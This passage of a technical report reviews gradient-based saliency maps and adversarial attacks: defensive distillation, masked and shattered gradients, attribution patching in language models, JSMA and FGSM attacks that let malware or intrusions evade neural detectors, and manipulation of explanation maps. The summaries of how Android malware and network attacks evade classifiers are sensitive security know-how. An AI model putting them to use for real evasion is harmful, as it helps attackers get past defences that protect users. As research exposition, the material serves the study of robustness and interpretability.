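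Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, undid the effect by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. A slightly modified JSMA then succeeded in 96.4% of attempts on distilled MNIST networks and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on a standard network. Choosing single pixels worked as well as choosing pairs, as expected when an attack uses probabilities.

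In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with their own optimisation methods and succeeded every time. With random targets on MNIST, they had to change 19 pixels on average, compared with 16 without distillation. As they raised the distillation temperature from 1 to 100, JSMA's success rate fell rapidly, but the correlation between temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find was −0.05. They also tested a distilled network on adversarial examples made with a standard one. If the standard network misclassified the examples confidently enough, the distilled network nearly always misclassified them too, even though the attack hadn't used the distilled network's gradients.

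Carlini and Wagner also blame the large logits for the failure of the version of JSMA that uses logits. But multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies all of that version's scores by the same factor, which doesn't change their order, so scale alone can't be the reason. Wiyatno and Xu's success with logits suggests that distillation may not stop that version at all. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why another attack, the fast gradient sign method, still failed after they divided the logits by T.

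### Masked gradients in other defences

A defence masks gradients when it deprives an attacker of useful derivatives without removing the adversarial examples. Distillation was one of many defences that did this. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks in the paper broke six of these completely and one partially.

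Some of these defences first passed the image through a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. If a classifier rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, most tiny changes to a pixel don't change the output, so the derivative is 0 almost everywhere. A saliency map of this classifier would be blank even if every pixel mattered. Athalye and colleagues get around such steps by running them as usual but treating their derivative as 1 when computing the gradient. This is reasonable because a rounded pixel has nearly the same value as the original.

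The two defences that did not mask gradients both trained the network on adversarial examples. The stronger one still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. So a defence can make a model less sensitive, but a small gradient isn't enough to distinguish this from masking. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of masking. For example, random search may find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, or an attack may fail even when it can change the image without limit. Someone reading a saliency map can run a similar check by changing the low-scoring features by realistic amounts, several at a time, and seeing whether the output changes. Changing them together matters because of cases like x2 and x3.

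### Large gradients on features that don't matter

Changing a feature's units rescales its derivative without changing any prediction. In the score 5a + b, for example, measuring a in units one-tenth as large reduces its derivative from 5 to 0.5, which is below b's derivative of 1. By choosing each feature's units separately, we could put any feature with a nonzero derivative at the top of a ranking by derivative size.

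Multiplying each derivative by the feature's standard deviation removes the units, but the scores then depend on the population as well as the model. Suppose a lender's model raises an applicant's score by 0.01 for every year of age. If the standard deviation of age is 15 years, age scores 0.15. Among students, where the standard deviation might be only 2 years, age would score 0.02 for the same model and applicant. This dependence is fine if the question is about a population, but the standard deviation can't be computed from the gradient alone.

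Pixels are all measured in the same unit, but some vary more than others. Some pixels near the edge of an image may be black in every training example. In a fully connected network, where every pixel has its own weights, each training step changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value of the pixel it multiplies. If black is 0, the weights of an always-black pixel stay at their random starting values, unless the training method also shrinks weights for other reasons, as weight decay does. The derivative for that pixel can therefore be large by chance. It would correctly describe the effect of turning the pixel slightly grey, and an attacker could exploit it, but the network did not learn to use that pixel from the training images.

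### Shattered gradients

A derivative can also be large over only a tiny distance. The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01. Its derivative is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which is 11 at x = 0 and −9 at x = 0.00314. Saliency scores computed at these two inputs would have opposite signs, and neither would be close to the function's overall slope of 1.

Deep ReLU networks can behave somewhat like this. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, then computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. The derivative changed gradually from one input to the next when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

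The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from input to output along which every ReLU is active (has a positive output). Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the ReLUs in a layer, and that a quarter are active for both of any two inputs. So in each layer, half of the ReLUs that are active for one input are also active for the other. After L layers, the two inputs share 1/2^L of their active paths, which is also the correlation between their gradients. For ten layers, this is about 0.001.

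The formula doesn't apply to inputs that are extremely close together, because they activate nearly the same ReLUs, and within one linear region the gradient doesn't change at all. The analysis also covers only untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. The correlation falls much more slowly, as 1/√L, in residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, if they also use batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling the values inside a network.

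In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers that differed only in how much their ReLUs were smoothed. They measured the graininess of each saliency map by how much fine detail it contained. On three datasets, the maps became grainier as the smoothed function got closer to a true ReLU. They conclude that the graininess reflects sharp transitions in the network itself rather than an error in the explanation.

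That seems right, and it means that a noisy-looking map can be perfectly accurate. It gives the true derivatives at that input, but they may hold over such a short distance that they are of little use for predicting the effect of any change a person would care about. ("Shattered gradients" has a different meaning for Athalye and colleagues, who use it for gradients that are missing or incorrect because of how a defence works.)

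### Gradient estimates inside language models

Researchers who study language models use the same approximation to find out which internal components produce a behaviour. The direct method, activation patching, runs the model on a prompt, replaces one component's value with its value from a different prompt, and measures how the output changes. In this report's terms, that change is a contribution, with the other prompt as the baseline. But activation patching takes a separate run for every component, and in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model, a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) involves 2.7 billion neuron values.

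Attribution patching replaces all those runs with a gradient:

estimated effect = (value on the other prompt − present value) · gradient at the present value

This is g·δ again, and it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the components together. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared such estimates with actual patching and found that they sometimes miss important components. One cause is saturated attention. An attention head compares a "query" with each token's "key" and puts the resulting scores through a softmax, which determines how much information the head takes from each token. Suppose one token's score leads by 10, and it gets 99.995% of the attention. If patching its key lowered that score by 12, its share would drop to 12%, but the gradient at the present value predicts a drop of about 0.05 percentage points.

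Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and in their tests on the model Pythia-12B it recovered many of the missed components. Another cause is cancellation. If a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9.5 through later layers, its total effect is 0.5, and a 5% error in the indirect effect can shrink the estimate to 0.025. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by recomputing the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then averaging the absolute values.

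Misses are the more harmful errors here, because researchers usually patch only the components with the highest estimates. They can catch inflated estimates this way, but they never check the components with estimates near zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest patching random groups of the remaining components to see how large an effect could still be hidden among them.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a related failure called "attention self-repair". When one attention score falls, the softmax shifts attention to other tokens. If those tokens carry the same information, the head's output hardly changes, so the gradient for that score is close to zero even when the information is essential. x2 and x3 are in the same situation at (1,1,1). The paper's remedy, GIM, changes how gradients pass through the softmax and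 other parts of the network.

Zhang and Wang measured the errors of attribution patching on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. In one GPT-2 case, an attention head with the seventh-largest true effect ranked only 27th by gradient because the estimate was 4.4 times too small. Adding the curvature term moved the head up to 12th.

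The curvature term reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations, though only slightly on some tasks. In the other, Pythia-410M on a task about choosing the right name, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the change was so large that the higher-order terms dominated. Splitting the change into five steps and recomputing the gradient and curvature at each brought the error down to 18%.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the network responds after the component, so fixes applied next to the component, such as Kramár and colleagues', are incomplete. They show that a neuron's own curvature predicts the curvature of the whole network very poorly. But Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly instead of estimating its curvature, and Zhang and Wang didn't include that method in their comparison, so it isn't clear how much error it would leave. Zhang and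 Wang's reliability score is useful but imprecise. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

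## Why do the scores change from input to input?

The gradient of a classifier's output S depends on the input unless S is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If the gradient is g at every point, moving in a straight line from the all-zero input to x adds g·x to the output, so S(x) = S(0) + g·x.

The ranking of features can stay the same even when the gradient changes. Logistic regression puts a linear score w·x + c through a two-class softmax, so the gradient of the probability P is P(1 − P)·w. Only the factor P(1 − P) varies with the input, and it scales every feature's gradient equally, so their order is fixed. With three or more classes, the order can change even if the logits are linear, because the softmax derivative weights the classes by their probabilities, which change with the input.

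The malware detector f = x1(x2 + x3 − x2·x3) gives these gradients for four apps:

| Input | Permissions | f | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | address book, texts, internet | 1 | (1,0,0) |
| (1,1,0) | address book, texts | 1 | (1,1,0) |
| (1,0,0) | address book | 0 | (0,1,1) |
| (0,1,1) | texts, internet | 0 | (1,0,0) |

All four gradients are correct. An app that can only read the address book cannot send the addresses anywhere, so taking away its access doesn't change its label, and x1 scores 0. Giving it either of the other permissions would get it flagged. The first and last apps have opposite labels but the same gradient, because x1 is the permission that would change the label of either one. Removing it would clear the first app, and adding it would get the last one flagged.

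### Pooling the scores

Averaging the gradient over all eight combinations of 0 and 1 gives (0.75, 0.25, 0.25), so x1 scores three times as high as either other feature. But an analyst who used this ranking to explain the label of (1,0,0) would name x1, even though removing that permission does not change that label.

In this example, the average describes the population very well. Scrambling x1 raised the detector's error rate by 3/8, and scrambling x2 or x3 raised it by 1/8. Each increase is exactly half that feature's average because f is linear in each feature when the others are fixed, so each derivative equals the effect of switching that feature from 0 to 1, and scrambling switches it half the time. The match also depends on the eight combinations being equally common.

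Suppose instead that 80% of apps are (1,0,0) and 20% are (1,1,1). The average gradient becomes (0.2, 0.8, 0.8), and x1 drops from first to last even though the detector is the same. Scrambling x1 now has no effect, because every app has that permission. Its average derivative is still 0.2 because the derivative measures the effect of changing x1, even though x1 never varies in this population.

Positive and negative derivatives can also cancel when averaged. The function x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 equals 1 when exactly one of its two features is 1, and 0 when both are 0 or both are 1. Its derivative with respect to x1 is 1 when x2 is 0 and −1 when x2 is 1, so the average over the four combinations is 0, even though switching x1 always changes the answer. Averaging the absolute values gives 1 instead, but it also keeps small wiggles from cancelling. For x + 0.01·sin(1000x), the average derivative is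 about 1, but the average absolute derivative is about 6.4.

### Counting the features that attacks change

Some network security researchers have pooled the results of adversarial attacks, rather than gradients, across inputs. Their classifiers use features of a network connection, such as its duration and protocol, to decide whether it is an intrusion. Wang (2018), in *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries*, tested adversarial attacks on neural networks trained on NSL-KDD, a public collection of connection records, and examined the roles of individual features in producing the adversarial examples.

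Alatwi and Morisset (2021) summarise Wang's results in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*. Wang used four methods, including JSMA and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every feature by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss. The classifier's AUC, which measures how well its scores separate the classes (0.5 is chance), fell from 0.94 to 0.44 under FGSM and 0.5 under JSMA, but only to 0.80 under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Accuracy on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service until it stops working, dropped from 93% to 24%. The four methods mainly used seven features, which therefore need better protection.

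That advice is sensible for security, but it is weaker evidence about what the classifier relies on. All four methods use derivatives of the same network, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the ranking. Counting changed features is also of little use for FGSM. In another experiment that Alatwi and Morisset describe, FGSM changed 100% of the features, while JSMA changed 6% on average.

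McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues rank features with FGSM in *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*. Their classifier separated ordinary traffic from one kind of denial-of-service attack with 100% accuracy, which FGSM reduced to 58.57%. They then removed the feature that FGSM had changed most, retrained the classifier, and repeated these steps. FGSM takes a step of the same size for every feature, so differences in how far the features moved can't come from the size of their derivatives. They may come from limits on the allowed values, or from differences between records in the direction of the step. A classifier trained on the 20 features they recommend is more robust to attack, but its accuracy on unaltered traffic is lower, at about 85%, so some of the features they dropped had been useful.

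A better test of a pooled ranking is whether it works on new inputs. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues ran this test in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), using a version of JSMA that can raise or lower a feature and keeps each record valid. For example, if the attack switches a connection's service to one that runs only over TCP, the algorithm also switches the protocol to TCP.

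They first ran this attack on half of the NSL-KDD test records, with "benign" as the target. For one of their five networks, the attack had 3,884 malicious records to disguise and changed about 4 of the network's 123 inputs on average. It succeeded on at least 99% of records in three of the four categories of malicious traffic, but on only 4% in the fourth, in which a user tries to gain administrator rights. They then counted how often the attack had raised or lowered each feature, and called the n most frequently changed features, with their directions, a "sketch". They made these same n changes to every record they attacked in the other half of the test set. They repeated the experiment on a second set of network records, UNSW-NB15, and on two image datasets.

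| Data | Size of sketch (n) | Success with features chosen for each input | Success with one sketch for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 6 | 99–100% | 100% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 9 | 100% | 88–100% |
| MNIST digits | 41 | 99–100% | 24–42% |
| Traffic signs | 104 | 94–99% | 27–44% |

Each range covers five networks that Sheatsley and colleagues trained on different parts of the data. A single short list of features works almost everywhere on network records but usually fails on images, even though choosing pixels separately for each image nearly always succeeds. The pixels that help turn a 7 into a 0 are different from those that help turn a 4 into a 0, so a pooled list can't suit every starting digit.

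The counts changed little when Sheatsley and colleagues reshuffled the training data, used different training settings, or counted different subsets of the adversarial examples. But sketches made from the NSL-KDD networks succeeded 65–98% of the time against logistic regression and only 16–50% against decision trees, so the ranking depends partly on the type of model.

Two of the most frequent changes were setting the service to IRC, an old chat system, and raising a count of file accesses. In the data, records that use IRC or have a high count are mostly benign, so the attack did show that the network had learned to treat these values as signs of harmless traffic. But the network may not depend on them for most records. If 1 record in 1,000 used IRC, every attack could still set the service to IRC, but scrambling the IRC feature would change its value in only about 0.2% of records, and the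 error rate could rise by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

The count also includes the extra changes required by the rules for a valid record, so a protocol feature can rank highly because the attack often changes a service that requires that protocol. The attack can often succeed without the features it changes most. When Sheatsley and colleagues restricted it to a random subset of the 41 original features, its success rate began to fall at about 12 features, and with five it still succeeded almost half the time. A high count therefore means that the feature was often useful to a particular attack for reaching a particular target. It doesn't show that the attack needed the feature, and it is even weaker evidence that the classifier needs it.

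### Rearranging a map without changing the label

The apps in the first table differ in whole permissions, so it isn't surprising that their gradients differ. But gradients can also change a great deal between two images that look identical. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested this in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, using 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They altered each photograph, limiting the change to each pixel value and requiring the label to stay the same, and compared the saliency maps before and after.

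Random noise was enough to change which pixels scored highest. When every pixel value was randomly moved up or down by 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This was true of plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's internal values with those for a reference input. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from an image of 50,000 would have about 2% in common.

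The maps change less visibly than this result suggests. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise didn't substantially change their overall shape, although small areas within them were sensitive. Many pixels on the same object probably have similar scores, so a little noise is enough to reorder them. The maps are therefore still useful for seeing roughly where the high scores are, but not for listing particular pixels.

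Three attacks changed the input deliberately to alter the scores. The first lowered the scores of the original top pixels, the second moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third raised the scores in a chosen region. In one example, the network still labelled a photograph as a trailer truck, but the highest scores moved from the truck to a cloud above it. The first two attacks reduced the overlap between the original and new top pixels far more than random noise did, without significantly changing the network's confidence. Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate but were still vulnerable.

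### Curvature and close scores

For a small change δ, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian. This is zero for a linear model. Ghorbani and colleagues then consider a linear score put through a curve, S = g(w·x), and show that the relative change in each feature's importance is

(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If δ moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of features even if the length of w stays at 1. If the weights are equal, the sum is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, and about 387 for an image with 150,000. Their maps for CIFAR-10 were indeed harder to disturb than those for ImageNet.

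But the formula gives the same relative change for every feature, so in this simple model all the scores grow or shrink together and their ranking never changes. In their experiments, Ghorbani and colleagues normalise each map to add up to 1, and after that step the scores themselves don't change either. A map can be rearranged only if the network has at least two such curves with different weights, so that a change in the input can strengthen one relative to the other. Deep networks have a great many, so the argument about the number of features may well carry over to them, but the simple model doesn't prove it.

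A saliency map can change while the output stays the same. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to the surface on which the output is constant, so if that surface is curved, an attacker can move along it and turn the gradient without changing the output. In the malware detector, f is x1·x2 when x3 = 0. At (0.82, 0.78, 0), f is 0.6396 and the gradient is (0.78, 0.82, 0.18), so x2 ranks first. At (0.78, 0.82, 0), f is the same, but the gradient is (0.82, 0.78, 0.14), so x1 ranks first. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski et al., 2019) attributes this kind of manipulation to curvature.

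The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere, so Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, while they searched for a perturbation. The perturbed images also changed the saliency maps of the original ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed the same replacement to make explanations more stable.

Curvature is only part of the cause. In the example above, the ranking flipped so easily because the two highest scores, 0.78 and 0.82, were close to begin with. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, derive a bound that includes both effects. If feature i scores higher than feature j, and an attacker can move the input by a distance of at most ε, the average gap between their scores on the way to the new input is roughly at least

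(gap at the original input) − (ε/2) × ‖H_i − H_j‖

where H_i and H_j are the Hessian's rows for the two features. A large gap can survive a lot of curvature, and a tiny gap can disappear with very little.

Chen and colleagues measured what share of the top k features stayed in the top k after an attack designed to change the ranking. On three tables of data with k = 8, ordinary networks kept 83% to 88%. A network that compares pairs of MNIST digits kept 59% of its top 50 pixels, and one that compares brain scans from a study of ADHD kept 45.5% of its top 50 features. Some of this difference is expected because eight features are a large share of most tables, while 50 pixels are a small share of an image. The share also depends on the attack. On the brain scans, an attack that maximised the squared difference between the maps before and after it left 81.1% of the top features in place, so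 testing with that attack alone would have made the ranking look much more stable.

Curvature is not the whole cause, because training networks to have less of it doesn't always make the scores more stable. A penalty on the estimated size of the Hessian raised the share of top features that survived from 59.0% to 85.2% on MNIST, but lowered it from 83.0% to 78.4% on data about bank customers. Widening the gaps between scores, without any penalty on curvature, raised the share to 100% on the bank data. Chen and colleagues also counted how many steps the attack needed to push any feature out of the top k, and the average gap predicted this number much better than the size of the Hessian did.

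### Can an unstable map be accurate?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that each saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at its own input, so if the two maps differ, the cause is the network, not the saliency method.

This reply is right about sensitivity. A saliency map should change when the network's response changes, and the response does change between the apps (1,0,0) and (1,1,1). If a method gave every app the same scores, the scores would be stable but wrong for most apps.

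The reply works less well if someone wants to know which parts of the image account for the label, because the gradient can be unstable even when the function is not. For example, x + 0.01·sin(1000x) rises steadily overall, but its derivative keeps changing sign. Shattered gradients can cause the same problem in deep networks. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses a map to choose where to take a biopsy. If two images of the same tissue produced contradictory maps, it wouldn't help the doctor much to learn that both maps were accurate.

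The measures in these experiments compare one map with another, so they can't show whether the network has started to use different parts of the image. A more direct test would make the same large change to both images. In the truck example, one could paint over the truck in each image, then the cloud instead, and compare how far the logit falls. If covering the truck had the same large effect in both images and covering the cloud had almost none, the second map would accurately record slopes that hold only over tiny distances. If covering the cloud mattered only in the second image, the network would be treating the two images differently. Even then, a high score wouldn't prove that the cloud was informative in that image, because gradients can also highlight features that are informative only in other inputs, a problem called feature leakage.

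Sometimes both maps may be partly right. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the highest-scoring pixels in a picture of a ship were on the front of its hull, and after an attack some of them were on the wheelhouse instead. They note that the wheelhouse may also be a reason for the label. Something similar happens with the malware detector when x1 = 1, x2 = 0.9 and x3 = 0.8. The derivatives for x2 and x3 are 0.2 and 0.1, and swapping the two features' values swaps their scores, while f stays at 0.98. A list of the top two features would then include x3 instead of x2, although either one alone would be enough to get the app flagged in both cases.

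## What changes when the gradient is recomputed after each step?

JSMA computes a new saliency map after every change, so only its first choice comes from the ranking at the original input. Its second choice comes from the ranking at an input that already contains the first change, and so on. If an attack changes 20 features one at a time, it picks each one from a ranking computed at a different input, so its list of changes describes a path through the input space.

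The rankings can change a great deal along a path. In the malware detector f = x1(x2 + x3 − x2·x3), suppose x1 = 1 and x2 = x3 = 0.9. The attacker wants class 0 but can't change x1, because the app has to keep its access to the address book. The attacker sets one of the other features to 0, recomputes the gradient, and continues.

| Input | f | Score of x2 | Score of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
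| (1, 0, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the original input, the scores of x2 and x3 are both 0.1. Based on the first gradient, setting both features to 0 should lower f by 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, which would leave the app in class 1. It actually lowers f by 0.99. Once x2 is 0, x3 is the app's only remaining way to send the addresses out, so the score of x3 rises to 1, and setting x3 to 0 flips the label.

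The missing 0.81 is the curvature term in Taylor's theorem, and all of it comes from the interaction between x2 and x3. Recomputing the gradient accounts for this interaction without requiring the Hessian.

The list of changes shows that setting both x2 and x3 to 0 flips the label, but we can't infer from its order which feature matters more. The first scores were tied, and if the attack had started with x3, x2 would have received the score of 1 instead.

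JSMA can't start at (1,1,1), where both scores are 0. If x3 were 0.99 instead, x2 would score 0.01. The attack could then set x2 to 0, which would raise x3's score to 1, and finish. Whether the attack finds the pair therefore depends on a difference of 0.01 in x3, even though that difference has no effect on f here.

### Adding features to Android apps

In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues tried this kind of attack on networks that detect Android malware. They used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. Each app has 545,333 yes/no features, such as whether it requests camera access or contains a particular network address. Most of these features are 0 (no) for any given app, and the average malicious app has only 62 that are 1 (yes).

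The attack is a version of JSMA for yes/no features. At each step, it recomputes the gradient of the "benign" probability and adds the missing feature with the largest derivative, considering only features the attacker is allowed to add. It adds at most 20 features and fails if no permitted addition has a positive derivative.

Grosse and colleagues trained networks with different hidden layers and different shares of malware in each training batch. This table gives some of their results. The success rate is the share of previously detected malware that got past the network.

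| Units in each hidden layer | Malware in training batches | Success rate | Average features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 50% | 84.05% | 11.5 |
| 10, 10 | 40% | 55.88% | 16.1 |
| 200 | 40% | 81.89% | 11.5 |
| 200, 200 | 10% | 78.28% | 11.0 |
| 200, 200 | 40% | 64.01% | 14.8 |
| 200, 200, 200, 200 | 40% | 62.66% | 14.6 |
| 200, 10 | 40% | 35.31% | 17.8 |

The table includes the highest and lowest rates among all the networks. (The paper's text puts the minimum at about 50%, but three networks in its results are below that.) Grosse and colleagues found no clear relation between a network's layers and its resistance to the attack. More malware in the training batches generally made the attack less successful, but the opposite happened in the two networks with layers of ten units.

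The gradient finds features that affect the networks' output. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) repeated the attack on a network that used 500 selected DREBIN features, adding at most 25 features to each app. The attack raised the share of malware that the network missed from 5.6% to 32.8%, while adding randomly chosen features raised it only to 6.0%. On a small dataset that describes 398 apps by their permissions, the gradient attack got all the malware past the network, and random additions had no effect.

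### Which features can appear in the list?

Unlike changing a pixel in an image, removing a feature from an app may break it. Grosse and colleagues therefore allowed only additions to the manifest, the file in which every Android app declares its permissions and components. An extra line there doesn't interfere with the app's code.

This rule excludes more than half of the features before the attack computes any derivatives. It allows changes only to the manifest features, of which there are about 234,000. The rest, which include calls to sensitive system functions and network addresses in the code, can never appear in the list of changes, however strongly they affect the network's output. The list also can't include anything the app already has, so it can't show which features got the app flagged. It can only contain missing manifest entries that would make the app look more benign.

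The detector in the running example is an extreme case. Adding a permission never lowers f, so an attack that can only add features will never get an app past it. The list would be empty for every app, even though the detector relies on all three permissions.

Grosse and colleagues also trained networks on manifest features alone, and the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. One possible reason is that the ordinary networks also used evidence from the code, which the attacker couldn't change. Grosse and colleagues attribute the rise to each feature having more influence when there are fewer of them. Both explanations may be true, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

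Podschwadt and Takabi also tested attacks that remove features, although they note that removal takes much more work because the attacker has to reproduce the malicious behaviour in another way. On the network with 500 features, 25.4% of malware evaded the detector with removals alone, and 27.0% did when the attack alternated between removals and additions. The removal attack selects from present features that count towards malware, while the addition attack selects from absent features that count against it. The two attacks can therefore produce lists with no features in common, even for the same network and app.

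Researchers now test different constraints separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an evaluation with two tracks. In one, the attacker changes up to 25, 50 or 100 entries in an app's list of features. In the other, the attacker edits the app file itself without breaking it, and knows neither the model nor its features.

### When a feature can only jump from 0 to 1

A derivative describes the effect of a slight change, but an app either has a permission or doesn't, so that feature can only jump between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with ReLU(x), which rises by 1 when x goes from 0 to 1. Its gradient at 0 is undefined and set to 0 by convention, so an attack that ranked features by derivative would ignore x. The opposite error is also possible. The function x(0.9 − x) has a slope of 0.9 at 0, but its value falls from 0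 to −0.1 when x goes from 0 to 1, so setting x to 1 to raise the function would slightly lower it.

For yes/no features, the derivative depends on how the model behaves at values that no real input has. Suppose we replace x2 with x2² in the malware detector. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the old and new detectors give the same output for every real app, and scrambling a feature has the same effect on both. But for the app (1,0,0), the derivative with respect to x2 is 1 in the old detector and 0 in the new one. Training on real apps doesn't directly favour either version, so some of the differences between saliency scores may come from how a network happens to behave between 0 and 1.

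Recomputing the gradient doesn't prevent the attack of Grosse and colleagues from making a counterproductive addition, because the attack recomputes it only after adding the feature. The attack can't undo that addition, which still counts toward its limit of 20 changes. Running the network on the altered app would show an addition's true effect, but testing every permitted addition at every step could take more than 4 million runs for one app, while the gradient attack needs at most 20 gradients.

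*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) examines attacks on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. It points out that ranking links by gradient assumes the gradient stays constant while a link switches on or off, and that the state of one link can affect the gradient for another link to the same node. Recomputing the gradient after each step corrects the second problem but not the first. Wu and colleagues mainly address the first, by using integrated gradients to average the gradient over the change from 0 to 1, but they rank all possible changes once, without recomputing the gradient.

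Another approach is to let the attack search over fractional values and round them at the end. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, found that simple rounding makes such attacks much less successful. Choosing more carefully which values to round restores much of their success, so an attack may fail because of the rounding and not because the detector is robust.

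### Removing words one at a time

Recomputation can also help to explain a prediction. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) developed input reduction, which removes the least important word, recomputes the importance of the others, and repeats this as long as the network's answer stays the same. A word's importance is how far the probability of the answer would fall without it. They estimated this from the gradient and the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network. Measuring the fall directly, by leaving out each word in turn, led them to remove the same words, so errors in the gradient don't explain the results.

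In one example, a network read a paragraph about where two American football teams had practised and answered the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The least important word was "Broncos". Without it, a person can't tell which team the question is about, but the network still gave the right answer with about 90% confidence, even when the question had been cut to "Where did practice Super?"

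Feng and colleagues tested three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about an image, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. At each step, their search could try removing any of several low-scoring words, to find the shortest text that kept the answer. The shortened texts averaged about 2.3 words for both kinds of question and 1.5 words for the sentences. People did much worse with the shortened texts on most tasks. On the questions about paragraphs, their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100. People split about evenly when asked to choose between these texts and randomly shortened ones.

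The importance scores changed sharply as words were removed. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, removing one other word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Feng and colleagues measured importance in this example by leaving each word out, so the shift was a real change in how the network responded. The removed word had little effect on the answer but a large effect on the importance of the other words, which they call second-order sensitivity. The same is true of x2 in the first table.

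Input reduction finds words that are enough to keep a prediction, but they aren't necessarily the most important ones. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019), a paper on classifying opinions, treats the words left just before the prediction changes as the most important. For an app with all three permissions, x2 and x3 both score 0, so input reduction can remove x2. Then x1 and x3 both score 1, and removing either would flip the label, so the process ends with x1 and x3. These are enough to get the app flagged, but x1 and x2 would have been enough too. Feng and colleagues' search likewise often found several different shortened texts of the same length.

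At (1,1,1), JSMA can't make progress but input reduction can, because it removes a feature that scores 0 and then benefits from recomputing the gradient.

A more serious problem is that the later steps measure the network on texts that nobody would write. In one example, removing words from a question about how Tesla spent some money left only "did", and the network's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. It seems unlikely that the network relied mainly on "did" in the full question. Perhaps the paragraph alone made its answer likely, and the network never learned to be uncertain about a meaningless question. By contrast, every step in the attack of Grosse and colleagues produces an app that could exist, although probably not one a developer would write.

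Feng and colleagues then trained the networks to make less confident predictions on the shortened texts. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, but the shortened questions about paragraphs grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0. The Tesla question was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?" Training may also have changed how the networks process full questions. Still, two networks with nearly the same accuracy produced very different lists of important words, partly because they behaved differently on text unlike anything people would ask them.

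When Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened sentences to a network with a different design, though, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, so the texts that remain aren't only a quirk of one network.

Later work has found that a lot of a language model's prompt can also be deleted without changing the continuation, but the remaining text can make more sense. *Evil twins are not that evil* showed this by shortening ordinary prompts.

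In that 2024 paper, more than 99.5% of the prompts could be shortened, by 23.8 tokens on average, and the last token mattered most.

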